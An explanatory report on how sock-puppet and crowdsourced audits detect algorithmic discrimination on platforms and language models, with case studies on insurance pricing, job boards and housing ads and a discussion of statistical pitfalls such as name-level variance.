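# Sock-puppet and crowdsourced audits of algorithmic discrimination: how they work and where they fail

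## What sock-puppet and crowdsourced audits are

Sock-puppet and crowdsourced audits are outside tests of whether an online platform treats groups of people differently. In a sock-puppet audit, the auditors run the accounts themselves, usually with software that poses as ordinary users. In a crowdsourced audit, real people use their own accounts to carry out set tasks, or share what the platform shows them. Researchers and journalists have used both methods on search engines, online shops, advertising systems and social media feeds, mostly without the companies' cooperation.

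In a small sock-puppet audit, an auditor might open two accounts on a job site with the same age, town, education and work history, but declare one male and the other female. The auditor has both accounts search for "accountant" at the same moment and saves the first page of results from each. If the male account's page lists six jobs paying over $100,000 and the female account's page lists three, that suggests the site treats them differently because of gender. But two accounts with identical details can also get different results, so one pair is not enough to show that gender caused the gap. The auditor therefore repeats the test with many pairs, assigning the genders in each pair by coin toss, and checks whether the gap persists across all the pairs.

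Datta and colleagues ran a similar audit of Google's advertising in 2015. They found that simulated men were more likely than simulated women to see ads for high-paying jobs, according to *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021), a review of 62 algorithm audits.

### Terms

The auditor in the job-site example has black-box access, which means they can give the system inputs and see its outputs but can't see its code, data or model. Sex, like race or age, is a protected characteristic, a trait on which the law restricts unequal treatment. The platform has only indirect signals of a person's sex, such as the box ticked on a profile in this example, or a first name or browsing history in other cases.

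The treatment is whatever the auditor deliberately varies between accounts, either a signal or something the account does. *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?* (Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which Boeker and Urman ran twin TikTok profiles that differed in language, location or the way they engaged with videos. Following other accounts changed the recommendations most. Personalisation, the fitting of results to a user's traits and history, is the reason nobody can check a platform for discrimination by looking at their own screen. It also makes audits hard to run, because two accounts that start out alike can get different results as soon as their clicks differ.

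"Treatment" also has a legal sense. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, as a job site would if it showed women fewer senior posts because they were women. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that is neutral on its face disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. A job site might cause it by ranking down every candidate with an employment gap, if more women than men had taken time out to raise children.

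The two-account test works well for the first kind of discrimination but is nearly useless for the second. Both accounts have the same work history, so a rule about employment gaps affects them equally and the test shows no difference. To detect the rule's effect, an auditor needs accounts that differ in the ways men and women really differ, which is one reason to recruit real people.

### From landlords to résumés

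The two-account test grew out of the audit study, a field experiment that sends matched testers or applications to a decision-maker to detect discrimination. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, trace the method to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups worked with researchers to document race relations. The groups had no civil rights statutes to enforce yet, so they relied on persuasion, and some returned to the businesses they had tested to discuss the findings.

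In the spring of 1977 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) expanded the method nationwide. About 300 Black and 300 white testers, in matched pairs, sought housing advertised in newspapers in 40 metropolitan areas and reported their experiences to researchers. HUD's *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* (1979) reported discrimination against Black people in both sales and rentals. HUD has repeated the study about once a decade. Its *Housing Discrimination Against Racial And Ethnic Minorities 2012* (2025) covers the fourth round, which took place in 28 metropolitan areas.

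Any two in-person testers differ in more than their race. They may also know what the study is looking for and unintentionally help produce it. To avoid these problems, researchers began sending written applications instead, in what are called correspondence studies. In the best-known of these, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with four fictitious résumés each, some under white-sounding names and some under Black-sounding ones. Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021) report in *Auditing Algorithms* that the white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks. One problem with this method is that a name may not signal race clearly.

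This control narrows what an audit can observe. Vecchione and colleagues cite an analysis by Quillian and colleagues of more than 100 audit studies of racial discrimination in hiring. Only 13 of the studies followed applicants as far as a job offer, and those 13 found substantial further discrimination after the callback. An audit of a job site's search page covers an even earlier stage, before anyone has applied.

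The first online audits were small. In 2012, Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor, searched Google for her own name and found an ad falsely suggesting that she had an arrest record. She then collected the ads Google showed for more than 2,000 names of real people. The ads were up to 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record for a Black-sounding name than for a white-sounding one. Metaxa and colleagues point out that the cause is hard to determine. Advertisers may have aimed the wording at Black-sounding names, or they may have supplied several versions and let Google's system pick whichever drew the most clicks. Sweeney could not tell from outside the system which had happened.

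### Five designs, and what each can show about cause

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed systematically applying audit studies to internet platforms. It opens with the example of SABRE, American Airlines' flight reservation system. Travel agents noticed that the first flight on the screen was often an American Airlines flight, even when it was longer and more expensive than the alternatives. The airline's president told Congress that this preferential display was the competitive reason for building the system. In 1984 regulators responded by requiring operators of reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

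One way to audit an algorithm is to get the code and read it, which Sandvig and colleagues call a code audit. They doubt that it would work. Companies guard their algorithms as trade secrets, and publishing them would help spammers. The more serious problem is that nobody will find an explicit instruction to discriminate against users who are not white, because what a ranking system does depends on the data that go into it. Even after Reddit published part of its ranking code, expert programmers disagreed in public about what that part did. A code audit gives the most direct view of the mechanism, but to learn how it affects people, the auditor usually has to run the code on data, which is a different audit design.

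The noninvasive user audit is at the other extreme. Researchers ask users what they have seen or get them to share their searches and results. They don't alter the platform, and users don't pretend to be anyone else. But researchers also don't assign users to different conditions, so causes are very hard to establish. If poorer users receive worse results, this might be because of their income, their location, their phones, or what they search for. Users may also misremember what they saw, and Sandvig and colleagues suggest browser plug-ins as a partial remedy. That approach has since become common as data donation, in which people share records of their normal use. Vecchione and colleagues cite The Markup's Citizen Browser, a panel of volunteers who installed a custom browser that recorded what Facebook and YouTube showed them. Data donation is now usually considered a form of crowdsourced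 audit, as it is in this report.

A scraping audit uses a script to send a platform repeated queries and record what comes back. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used one to count the 76,897 micro-genres into which Netflix sorted films. Sandvig and colleagues say that scraping involves no randomisation or manipulation, and so has the same difficulty establishing cause as asking users. This seems too strong, because Sweeney varied the name in her queries, and her study was a scrape by Bandy's classification. But a plain scrape doesn't vary who is asking, which is the variable that matters if the worry is that a platform treats its own users unequally.

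A sock-puppet audit is the classic audit study with software in place of the testers. Because the auditor decides which account gets which trait, a difference that holds up over enough accounts can be read as evidence that changing the signal changed the output. Auditors can also give puppets traits that real people may not want to discuss with a researcher, such as poverty, sexual orientation or HIV status. However, the design depends on deception and feeds false data into the platform, and its causal finding concerns accounts with no real users behind them. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) argues that without a benchmark from real users it is impossible to say whether an effect generalises beyond the artificial profiles. The causal finding still stands, but the lack of a benchmark limits what anyone can conclude about how often real people meet the effect, or how large it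 is for them.

In a crowdsourced audit, people do the testing instead of software. Sandvig and colleagues envisioned recruiting them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. A researcher could pay people around the world to run the same searches and save the results, which would vary location without deceiving anyone. Volunteers could instead act as secret shoppers under assumed identities.

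Sandvig and colleagues write that a crowdsourced audit differs from a sock-puppet audit only in using human testers. That is true when the testers are secret shoppers, but in many later audits people have taken part as themselves, with their own profiles and browsing histories. A researcher can randomly assign these participants a search to run, but not a sex or a race. If the women in the sample see different jobs from the men, the audit shows what the platform delivers to actual women and men, which a sock-puppet audit cannot do. But it doesn't show whether the difference is due to their sex, their careers, their past clicks or something else in their accounts.

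### Why Sandvig and colleagues preferred the crowd

Of the five designs, Sandvig and colleagues found the crowdsourced audit "the most useful and promising for future work". Their reasons were mostly practical. They expected US anti-hacking law to make automated accounts unworkable in many important cases, while a paid human doing the same clicking would probably be safe, a contrast they thought absurd. They also thought that hiring testers the traditional way would be too slow, since finding a pattern in an algorithm takes far more tests than finding one in a letting agency. For inference alone, their account favours the sock puppet, which they credit with "a great deal of control over the manipulation and data collection". Their preference for crowdsourcing is therefore not a judgment that it gives better evidence of cause.

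### One platform instead of many landlords

A housing audit estimates how common discrimination is among landlords, and the 1970s studies did not set out to draw conclusions about any one landlord. Algorithm audits nearly always target a named company. Sandvig and colleagues give two reasons. Each platform has its own interface and sign-up process, so auditors have to build software specifically for it. Online markets are also so concentrated that a survey of "all search engines" would be a pretence, since Google handled as much as 98% of searches in some countries at the time. They conclude that an algorithm audit is closer to investigative reporting or a prosecutor's inquiry than to a representative survey, and that the company is likely to fight back.

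Auditing a platform rather than many landlords also changes what a large sample can show. Three hundred landlords make their decisions separately, so a study of them provides some evidence about landlords in general. Three hundred pairs of accounts on one job site all test the same decision-maker. Adding pairs gives a more precise estimate of what that site did that week but no evidence about other sites, and an overnight change to the ranking system can make the finding out of date. However, a landlord's prejudice affects only the people who apply to that landlord, whereas a platform's rule can affect every user, so even a small gap in treatment may be worth knowing about.

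Audits are easy to confuse with the experiments that platforms routinely run on themselves. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a page to different users to learn how they respond. The subject of an audit, as Metaxa and colleagues put it, is the system, and the auditor usually works without the owner's consent.

### How often auditors have used each design

Bandy's review and *WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) both count the published audits. *WEIRD Audits?* covers the period up to the end of 2024. The columns add up to more than the number of audits because some studies used two methods.

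| Design | Bandy: 62 audits, to 2020 | Urman and colleagues: 176 audits, to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scraping with no simulated user | 30 | 87 |
| Sock puppets (in the later review, personalised scraping) | 12 | 48 |
| Crowdsourcing | 16 | 32 |
| Carrier puppets (in the later review, repurposing) | 3 | 10 |
| Code audit | 4 | 1 |
| Experiments led by the platform | not counted | 3 |

Carrier puppets are accounts whose actions reach real users, for instance by placing real advertisements.

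By these counts, sock puppets have overtaken the design that Sandvig and colleagues recommended, though differences in definitions may explain some of this. Urman and colleagues dropped the sock-puppet category because modern websites often force researchers to automate a browser even when they are not imitating a user. Instead, their review counted studies that modelled a particular kind of user. It also left out systems that the public cannot use directly.

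Bandy classed 21 of the 62 audits as being about discrimination. By his listing, 11 of those were scrapes, five used sock puppets and two used crowdsourcing (one study used both sock puppets and crowdsourcing). Scrapes don't control who is asking, but most of these tested things like face-analysis software or the ranking of job candidates shown to recruiters, where the people at risk are the ones in the data, not the ones typing the query. A scrape is adequate for those questions. Sock puppets and crowdsourcing are more useful when the person at risk is the user.

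Audits of that sort have not grown as fast as the field. Urman and colleagues found more than 30 audits a year in 2023 and 2024, against fewer than five a year before 2017. In every year since 2018, over two-thirds of them have concerned what Bandy calls distortion, such as misinformation or partisan slant. Price discrimination, a common early topic, has had comparatively little attention lately. Only 46 of the 176 studies looked at any group trait. Of the 38 that considered gender, 32 treated it as binary, and 11 of the 17 that considered race dealt only with the United States. Auditors learned much of what they know about running puppets and recruiting volunteers while studying conspiracy videos and election searches.

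## Building matched synthetic identities

How hard it is to build two matching identities depends on how the platform learns about its users. An insurer collects everything it needs on a one-page quote form. A job board keeps a full profile and records what the user does next. An advertising network usually asks nothing and infers what people are like from the websites they visit.

Three audits built synthetic identities in different ways. Fabris, Mishler and colleagues filled in car insurance quote forms for invented drivers (*Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance*, 2021). Zhang and Kuhn created male and female job seekers on China's four largest job boards (*Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, 2025). Asplund, Eslami and colleagues trained browser profiles to resemble people of a particular race or gender, then recorded the housing ads and listings those profiles were shown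 (*Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets*, 2020).

| Audit | Same for both identities | Different | What the platform sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabris and colleagues | Age, city, car, mileage, claim history, job and family status | Birthplace or gender | The answers on the form and the browser session |
| Zhang and Kuhn | Age, education, experience, city, current job and desired job | Declared gender, with a name to match | The profile, then its job applications and recruiters' reactions to it |
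| Asplund and colleagues | The pages and searches in the test itself | The training the browser received beforehand | Whatever cookies and other trackers report about the browser |

### Changing one field on a form

To get a car insurance quote, Italian drivers have to state their gender and birthplace. Yet a 2011 European Court of Justice ruling bars insurers from setting premiums by gender, and in 2014 the Italian insurance regulator asked insurers to stop using country of birth. The request followed a lawsuit by a Tunisian citizen who had lived in Italy since 1992 and whose insurer had quoted him 30% more because of his citizenship.

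The easiest rule to test is one against using a particular field. If an insurer ignores birthplace, two forms that differ only in birthplace must get the same price. Fabris and colleagues write this as f(s, x) = f(s′, x), where f is the pricing algorithm, s and s′ are two values of the sensitive field, and x is the rest of the form. Computer scientists call this property fairness through unawareness.

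In July 2020 the auditors submitted forms for 2,160 drivers to a popular comparison site, which returned quotes from nine insurers. The drivers covered every combination of two genders, six birthplaces, three ages, three cities of residence, two cars, two mileages and six claim histories, except that no 18-year-old had the more powerful car, which Italian law doesn't let them drive. All of them were employed, single and childless. Each driver born in Laos therefore matched one born in Milan on everything except birthplace. The auditors submitted the 12 gender and birthplace versions of each driver one after another in random order, so that a price change during the day would not look like an effect of birthplace.

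Drivers born in Milan did best. The table gives the median surcharge for an otherwise identical driver born elsewhere.

| Born in | Cheapest quote | Average of the five cheapest |
|---|---|---|
| Rome | €10 | €7 |
| Romania | €17 | €39 |
| Naples | €27 | €53 |
| Laos | €56 | €78 |
| Ghana | €57 | €84 |

Gender changed the prices, sometimes in favour of the man and sometimes of the woman, and the effects cancelled out to give a median difference of zero. When the auditors compared the average of the five cheapest quotes, only 39% of the male-female pairs came within €5 of each other, compared with 89% when they submitted the same form twice. Some of the price differences came from insurers not quoting at all. In the pairs where the man had the largest advantage, the insurer with his cheapest quote was missing from the woman's page 84% of the time.

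That December, Fabris and colleagues repeated part of the audit on one insurer's own website, because the comparison site might have been adjusting the prices. They collected 288 quotes for 32-year-olds with good claim histories. Quotes for drivers born in Ghana or Laos were a median of €213 higher than those for drivers born in Milan, and over €1,000 higher in some pairs.

In this smaller test, the insurer's form asked when the driver had arrived in Italy, and the auditors answered 2004, two years before the driver got a licence. That answer also undercut a possible defence. One insurer had told Italy's anti-discrimination office that birthplace was a proxy for the country where a driver had learned to drive.

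Fabris and colleagues also note that only 69 Laotian citizens lived in Italy, too few for an insurer to have estimated their risk from data. They take this as a sign that someone set the surcharge by judgment. That may be right, but the insurer's surcharges for Ghana and Laos were identical at the median and at the extreme, which suggests it put both countries in one category. It could have estimated a surcharge for that larger group. Either way, it was using birthplace, which the regulator had asked insurers not to use.

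Auditors who keep a field equal across profiles must still choose a value for it. Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2025), in *Testing software for non-discrimination*, repeated the audit in January 2024 with 7,680 queries and also varied marital status, education and employment. The average of the five cheapest quotes was a median of €99 higher for drivers with no qualifications than for drivers with a master's degree. A birthplace gap measured only among employed, single drivers may therefore be larger or smaller for other drivers.

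Birthplace still affected prices in 2024. On the cheapest quote, the median surcharge compared with drivers born in Milan was €125 for drivers born in Morocco and €103 for those born in China. These surcharges are higher than the 2020 ones for drivers born in Ghana and Laos, but the countries and the mix of drivers had changed, so the figures don't show that the surcharge for foreign-born drivers grew.

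### A matched pair of job seekers

A synthetic applicant needs only a few plausible answers for an insurance form, but a believable career history for a job board. Zhang and Kuhn based their profiles on 50 real job ads and 50 real résumés for each type of job. Every applicant had a job in the field, earned a typical wage for it and met the most common requirements for the next job. The boards generated the résumés from each profile's fields, so paired applicants could not differ in layout or writing style.

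On each of the four boards, the researchers created profiles for 35 types of job in four cities. Each combination of job type and city had a younger man and woman with three years of experience and an older man and woman with 13, for a total of 560 profiles per board and 2,240 in all. The man and woman in a pair went live at the same moment, and the researchers saved the top 100 jobs on each list before clicking on anything with either profile. Three times over the following weeks, they used both profiles to apply to the first ten jobs on their respective lists, to see how the recommendations changed.

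Across the experiment, 12.4% of the jobs on each person's list did not appear on the other's. The rate ranged from about 8% to about 16% depending on the board. This difference alone does not measure bias, because two lists can contain different jobs that are equally good. So Zhang and Kuhn compared the jobs only the man saw with those only the woman saw. The men's jobs paid 1.5% more, required 7% more experience and came more often from firms with at least 1,000 employees. Education requirements did not differ significantly.

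The wording differed too. The women's ads more often asked for patience and carefulness, or specified facial features and figure. The men's ads more often mentioned leadership and work under pressure.

The size of these gaps depends on whether the jobs shown to both members of a pair are counted. Over the full lists, women's recommendations paid only 0.2% less, or under 400 yuan a year on an average advertised salary of about 206,000. The gap in stereotypically female wording was 0.07 standard deviations (a measure of how much the ads vary). In an August 2024 version of the paper, Zhang and Kuhn reported that gap as 0.58 standard deviations, because they counted only jobs that one member of the pair saw and the other did not. Both figures are correct, but the smaller one is the better guide to what a woman using these boards would notice.

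The gaps were already there in the first lists, before any profile had done anything or any recruiter had reacted. The boards had only the profiles to use then, so they must have been using gender, which Chinese law allows. Each profile had both a declared gender and a matching name, so the boards could have taken gender from either. Zhang and Kuhn think a board is unlikely to infer gender from a name when gender is a mandatory field. That's a reasonable assumption, but testing it would require profiles whose name and declared gender don't match.

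The tight matching also limits what the audit could find. Both members of a pair had the same occupation and had told the board they wanted to stay in it, so the design would mostly miss any tendency to steer women into administration and men into engineering. Zhang and Kuhn acknowledge this, and expected any steering to show up in subtler things like working hours and the personalities employers prefer. The small gaps they found are therefore gaps within occupations, and don't show that the boards treat men and women nearly alike overall.

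### An identity taught through browsing

Many platforms don't ask users about the trait an auditor wants to study. For example, a news site that carries housing ads has no field for race, and its ad network chooses ads based on browsing history. To test such a system, the auditor has to create a browsing history for each synthetic identity.

The usual procedure starts with a browser that has no cookies, the small files that let sites and ad networks recognise a returning visitor. A script (or, in some recent work, a language model playing a persona) then visits sites that one group uses much more than other groups do. Trackers embedded in the pages log the visits. After this training, the auditor opens the same test pages in every profile and compares what appears.

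Asplund and colleagues ran two audits with profiles they had trained to represent a race, a gender or a combination of the two. In one they collected ads from several websites, and in the other they recorded the order in which large housing and real-estate sites listed recommended properties. Karahalios (2020) released the paper's data, which run from December 2018 to March 2019. For each ad, the data include its image, the page it appeared on and how the profile had been trained. For each visit to a housing site, they include the location searched and the place, price and number of rooms of the top listings.

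They found that the number and type of housing ads differed with a profile's race, and that the order of recommended properties differed with its gender. Both results matter for fair housing, because people can't apply for listings they never see. But "race" and "gender" are weaker labels here than in the two other audits, because the Italian insurers were given a birthplace, while the ad networks had a list of visited pages and may never have linked it to a race. Asplund (2019), in a master's thesis on the same audits, wrote of a profile's "perceived" race or gender.

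They tested for what they call indirect discrimination, a correlation between the content and the user's protected traits "even if the system does not know or use these features explicitly". By that standard, it is discrimination if the browsing habits of Black users lead to different housing ads, whether or not the network inferred that the users were Black. But the profile's browsing habits have to be realistic, because if few Black users browse that way, few would see the same ads.

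Training can also fail, because the network may not use the visits or may infer something from them that the auditor didn't intend. So an auditor has to verify a profile as well as train it, and Asplund and colleagues set out requirements for both. The simplest check is to look at what the platform discloses. Google, for example, has given users a page showing the gender it has on file for them. In their 2015 audit of job ads, Datta and colleagues avoided the training problem by setting the gender on that page directly.

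Race is harder to check because platforms seldom show users a race they have inferred. An auditor can look for changes in ads unrelated to housing, such as those for products marketed to a particular racial group. If those ads change, the training has affected which ads the system shows, but the auditor can't tell whether the system responded to race or to an interest correlated with race.

### What else a name signals

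Names seem to be an easier way to signal race, and employers, landlords and websites all see them, but people infer more than race from a name. In their 2004 résumé study, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan considered whether employers were inferring social class from the names and found little evidence that they were.

Later research makes it harder to rely on first names to signal race alone. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, asked people what race they associated with various first names. They were less likely to perceive a name as Black if it was more often chosen by highly educated Black mothers (Jalen, Nia) than by less educated ones (DaShawn, Tanisha). Americans also tend to assume that people with typically Black or Hispanic names have less education.

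A résumé from Tanisha clearly signals race, but an employer who rejects it may be reacting partly to class. Using the name Nia reduces that problem, but if employers don't take Nia for a Black woman, the audit may miss discrimination. *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* (Crabtree, Kim and colleagues, 2023) provides pre-tested names and data on how people perceive them. An auditor can use such data to choose names that differ in perceived race but are as close as possible in perceived income and education. Using many names per group is also safer than using one or two, because an odd association with a single name then has less effect on the result.

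Surveys like these only measure how people interpret names. They are a good guide to what a recruiter will associate with the name Tanisha, but ranking software may have learned quite different associations from its data, or may not use the name field at all.

Using names that signal both race and class is a problem if an audit finds a difference in treatment, because nobody can tell which is responsible. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), an audit of housing recommendations from AI models, compared names that signal both higher-status race and higher-status class with names that signal neither. It did not find that the models favoured the first group. The paper argues that the mixture strengthens this result, because bias by race and bias by class would have pushed in the same direction, which should have made a difference easier to detect. This seems right as long as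 the models read the names as intended and didn't favour one group by race and the other by class.

Another option is to state the trait outright. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) asked seven language models to recommend postcodes to home buyers, some described as Black, Hispanic or white and the rest with no race stated. Stating race avoids guesswork about what a name signals, and including buyers with no stated race shows which groups the models treat differently from the default. But this method is less realistic, because a real home buyer may never mention their race, whereas nearly every application includes a name. Some scholars doubt that any signal can vary race "alone", even in principle.

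### What else a browsing history signals

A browsing history reveals far more about a user than a name does. Suppose an auditor gives two profiles the same age, location and device, but trains the female profile on parenting sites and the male profile on sports sites. If a property site then shows the female profile more houses with gardens, it may be responding to gender or to signs that the user has children. The result could also come from any other difference between parenting sites and sports sites.

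Auditors can deal with this by training several groups of female profiles on sites with little in common, such as women's health, fashion and professional networks for women. If all of these groups get more listings for houses with gardens than the male profiles do, parenthood is an unlikely explanation. Auditors can also add male profiles trained on sites for fathers. If the father and mother profiles get the same listings, the site was responding to parenthood.

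Sometimes, however, discrimination works through a profile's interests. *How Facebook's Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity* reports that in 2021 advertisers could still use cultural interest groups to target Facebook users by race and ethnicity. If a landlord used those groups to keep ads away from Black users, an auditor who matched every profile on cultural interests would remove the difference the landlord was using to discriminate. An auditor who wants to know whether a group gets worse results should give each group's profiles the interests typical of that group.

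### When no difference proves little

All three designs depend on the platform's algorithm using the signal. A site might collect a declared gender only for its own statistics, or an ad network might discard a browsing history that is only a few days old. The audit would then find no difference between the two identities, even if the platform discriminates against real people.

Auditors can guard against this by including a signal that should affect the outcome. Fabris and colleagues varied age, city and claim history along with the protected traits, and all three had large effects on price, which showed that the insurers' systems were responding to the forms. Mileage had little effect, even though people who drive more should have more accidents. The auditors suspect insurers give mileage little weight because they can't verify it. If gender had had as little effect as mileage, the auditors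 could have concluded that these insurers made little use of the gender field, but not that they treat men and women alike.

A platform can produce biased results without using demographic fields, because the rest of a real user's data can carry much of the same information. *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019) compared Facebook's ordinary audience-building tool with a version from which the company had removed demographic features. It tested for bias by gender, age and race, and found that removing the features can fail to prevent biased audiences. Matched pairs hold the rest of the user's data constant, so they can miss this kind of bias.

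### When well-matched pairs still mislead

Economists found a further problem with matching in the older audit studies. In a review of paired housing tests, Oh and Yinger (2015) require that testers have no unusual traits that would affect their treatment relative to their partners. James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued in 1993 that more is needed. Even if the two groups of testers match on average in everything the auditor can't observe, a difference in how much those traits vary within each group can lead the auditor to find discrimination where there is none, or miss it where it exists.

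Suppose employers score applicants out of 100 and interview anyone who reaches 70. An auditor sends them résumés worth 60 points, half from men and half from women. Each employer then adds or subtracts points for things the résumé doesn't cover, such as reliability. For each sex, these adjustments follow a bell curve with an average of zero, so employers on the whole don't favour either. But the adjustments vary more for men, with a standard deviation of ten points against five for women.

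Men and women both need ten extra points for an interview. That is one standard deviation for men, so about 16% of them get one, but two standard deviations for women, so only about 2% do. The audit would show men getting seven times as many interviews, although employers rate the two groups the same on average. If the auditor had sent résumés worth 80 points, 84% of the men and 98% of the women would have got interviews.

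The same mechanism can hide discrimination. The last column of the table shows the result if employers also take five points off every woman's score because she is a woman.

| Résumé worth | Men interviewed | Women interviewed, no penalty | Women interviewed, five-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 points | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 70 points | 50% | 50% | 16% |
| 80 points | 84% | 98% | 84% |

An auditor who sent only 80-point résumés would find that employers interview 84% of both groups, and would miss the penalty completely.

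In 2012 the economist David Neumark published a correction that requires the auditor to send résumés of differing quality and compares how much a better résumé helps each group. In the table, moving from 70 to 80 points takes men from 50% to 84%, a shift of one standard deviation on a bell curve. The same ten points take the penalised women from 16% to 84%, a shift of two, so the spread among women must be half the spread among men. The auditor can then work out the penalty. Men have an even chance of an interview with a 70-point résumé and women need 75, so employers are taking off five points.

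The correction depends on the assumption that employers value a better résumé equally whoever sends it. If they gave women less credit than men for the same degree, this would wrongly appear in the calculation as a difference in spread. An auditor who varies several qualifications can partly check the assumption, because a difference in spread should change all their effects in the same proportion. The calculation also requires a distribution of known shape, such as a bell curve.

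The original causal finding still holds. In the 60-point audit, changing the name from a man's to a woman's led to fewer interviews, and a woman turned down this way has a grievance whatever the employer's reason. But without the correction, the auditor can't say that employers hold a lower opinion of women, or that the gap would be similar for stronger or weaker applicants.

The problem arises wherever a score has to pass a cut-off. Prices don't have a cut-off, so the problem largely doesn't affect the gaps in euros that Fabris and colleagues measured. An insurer's decision whether to offer a quote probably does have one, as do a job board's top ten and an auction for ad space on a page. Profiles trained by browsing are especially vulnerable because an ad network's estimates may vary more among profiles in one group than in the other, for reasons the auditor can't see.

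Neumark's remedy requires profiles that vary in relevant traits, so auditors have to plan for it from the start. Fabris and colleagues had this variation because they tested every combination of car, age and claim history. Zhang and Kuhn gave every profile the usual qualifications for its job, which made the pairs realistic but left little variation in quality. An auditor of housing ads could have half the profiles in each group also browse expensive properties, then check whether this changes the ads by the same amount for both groups.

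## Choosing which identities, actions and outcomes to test

Every trait an auditor varies multiplies the number of profiles to test. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), an audit of how language models treat invented company founders, combined two genders, six origins, three names for each gender and origin, two levels of education and three countries of study, for a total of 216 founders. Submitting each founder 25 times took 5,400 queries for one run of one model. Testing five ages as well would have taken 27,000.

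Auditors can limit the number of tests they need by drawing each profile's traits at random instead of testing every combination. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies, randomising race, sex, age, clubs, pronouns and qualifications. Few applicants were exactly alike, but half had distinctively Black names, so the estimate for race draws on all the applications. Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names.

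This approach gives less precise results for rare traits. About a tenth of the applicants listed an LGBTQ club, and the standard error for that effect was three times as large as the one for race. The effect of one trait can also depend on another. The penalty for a Black name was 1.4 percentage points larger for women than for men, so an audit that used only men's names would have understated the penalty.

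Possible sequences of actions multiply even faster than combinations of traits. *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* (Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand, 2024) found that YouTube offered at least 40 recommendations alongside each video. Each click leads to at least 40 more, so there are at least 40ⁿ possible paths after n clicks, which is 1,600 after two and about ten quadrillion after ten. Each path also needs its own account, because watching a video changes the later recommendations. Chandio and colleagues followed five paths. They always chose the top recommendation on one, the bottom recommendation on another, and positions in between, mostly near the top, on the other three.

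An auditor can also test only a sample of the ways to word a query. Pitenin (2026), in *Invisible to the Machine*, asked four AI assistants to recommend cafés, restaurants and bars in Bali, and worded each request six ways. When Perplexity got the same request twice, an average of 40% of the venues in either answer appeared in both. Rewording the request reduced the overlap to 19%. If an auditor worded the requests for a male and a female persona differently, much of the difference between the answers could come from the wording.

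An audit tests only the treatments the auditor picks. If they resemble what real users do, the result gives some indication of what users typically experience. For this reason, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) bases its personas on survey data instead of letting a language model invent them. An auditor can also pick extreme treatments to find out whether a platform ever behaves badly, but the result won't measure how often it does.

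### How many names to use

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a job site shows fewer well-paid jobs to people with Black-sounding names. The outcome is the percentage of jobs on the first page that are well paid. The auditor can create 200 accounts per group and has to decide how many names to spread them over.

Variation between names can be a bigger problem than variation between accounts with the same name, even when it is smaller. Suppose results differ between names with a standard deviation of 5 points, and between accounts with the same name with a standard deviation of 20 points. An auditor with 200 accounts can average out much of the variation between accounts, but may have only two names to average over.

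Let K be the number of names in a group and m the number of accounts per name. The result for account i with name j is

y = μ + aⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where μ is the group's true average, aⱼ is the quirk of that name and eᵢⱼ is the quirk of that account. All m accounts with a name share the same aⱼ, so adding accounts doesn't average it out. The group's average therefore contains K independent name quirks and Km independent account quirks, and its variance is

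σ²(names)/K + σ²(accounts)/Km

The difference between two independent groups has twice that variance. The standard error, which measures how far the estimated difference would typically be from the truth, is the square root:

SE = √(2 × [25/K + 400/200])

| Names per group | Accounts per name | Variance from names | Variance from accounts | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
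| 2 | 100 | 12.5 | 2 | 5.4 points |
| 10 | 20 | 2.5 | 2 | 3.0 points |
| 50 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.2 points |

The 50-name audit is more than twice as precise with the same number of accounts. With two names, using ten times as many accounts would only reduce the standard error from 5.4 to 5.0.

An auditor who ignores the names and treats the 200 accounts as independent will calculate a standard error of about 2 points in every row. That's nearly right with 50 names, but with two, the auditor would call any gap of more than about 4 points significant, and gaps that large would occur by chance about 45% of the time instead of 5%. Collecting more data makes this worse, because the calculated error shrinks while the real one doesn't. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) notes that the false-positive rate can rise towards 100%.

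Psychologists have the same problem when they use a few photographs or words to represent a whole category. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, recommend a statistical model that includes variation between stimuli as well as between participants. If every name has the same number of accounts, a simpler option is to average the results for each name and then compare the names. With two names in each of two groups, the auditor has only four averages to compare and can easily see how little evidence there is.

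Auditors can also express this loss as a "design effect", 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of accounts per name and ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from names. Here ρ is 25/425, or 0.059. With 100 accounts per name, the design effect is 6.8, so 200 accounts carry as much information as about 29 independent ones. The formula works for anything an auditor reuses, such as prompts. *Who Gets Named* (2026), an audit of which people AI models mention, collected 2,400 answers to 120 prompts. Answers to the same prompt were alike (ρ was 0.258), so the 2,400 answers carried as much information as about 407 independent ones.

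Many audits have used few names. *Audits as Evidence* (2019) describes a hiring experiment by Nunley and colleagues with eight names, four per race. *Auditing a Moving Target* lists its small number of names as a limitation. *AgentFairBench* (2026) used 30 names, five per group, and recalculated its results with each name left out in turn. This helps detect whether a single unusual name is skewing the results, but five names still provide less information than 50 would.

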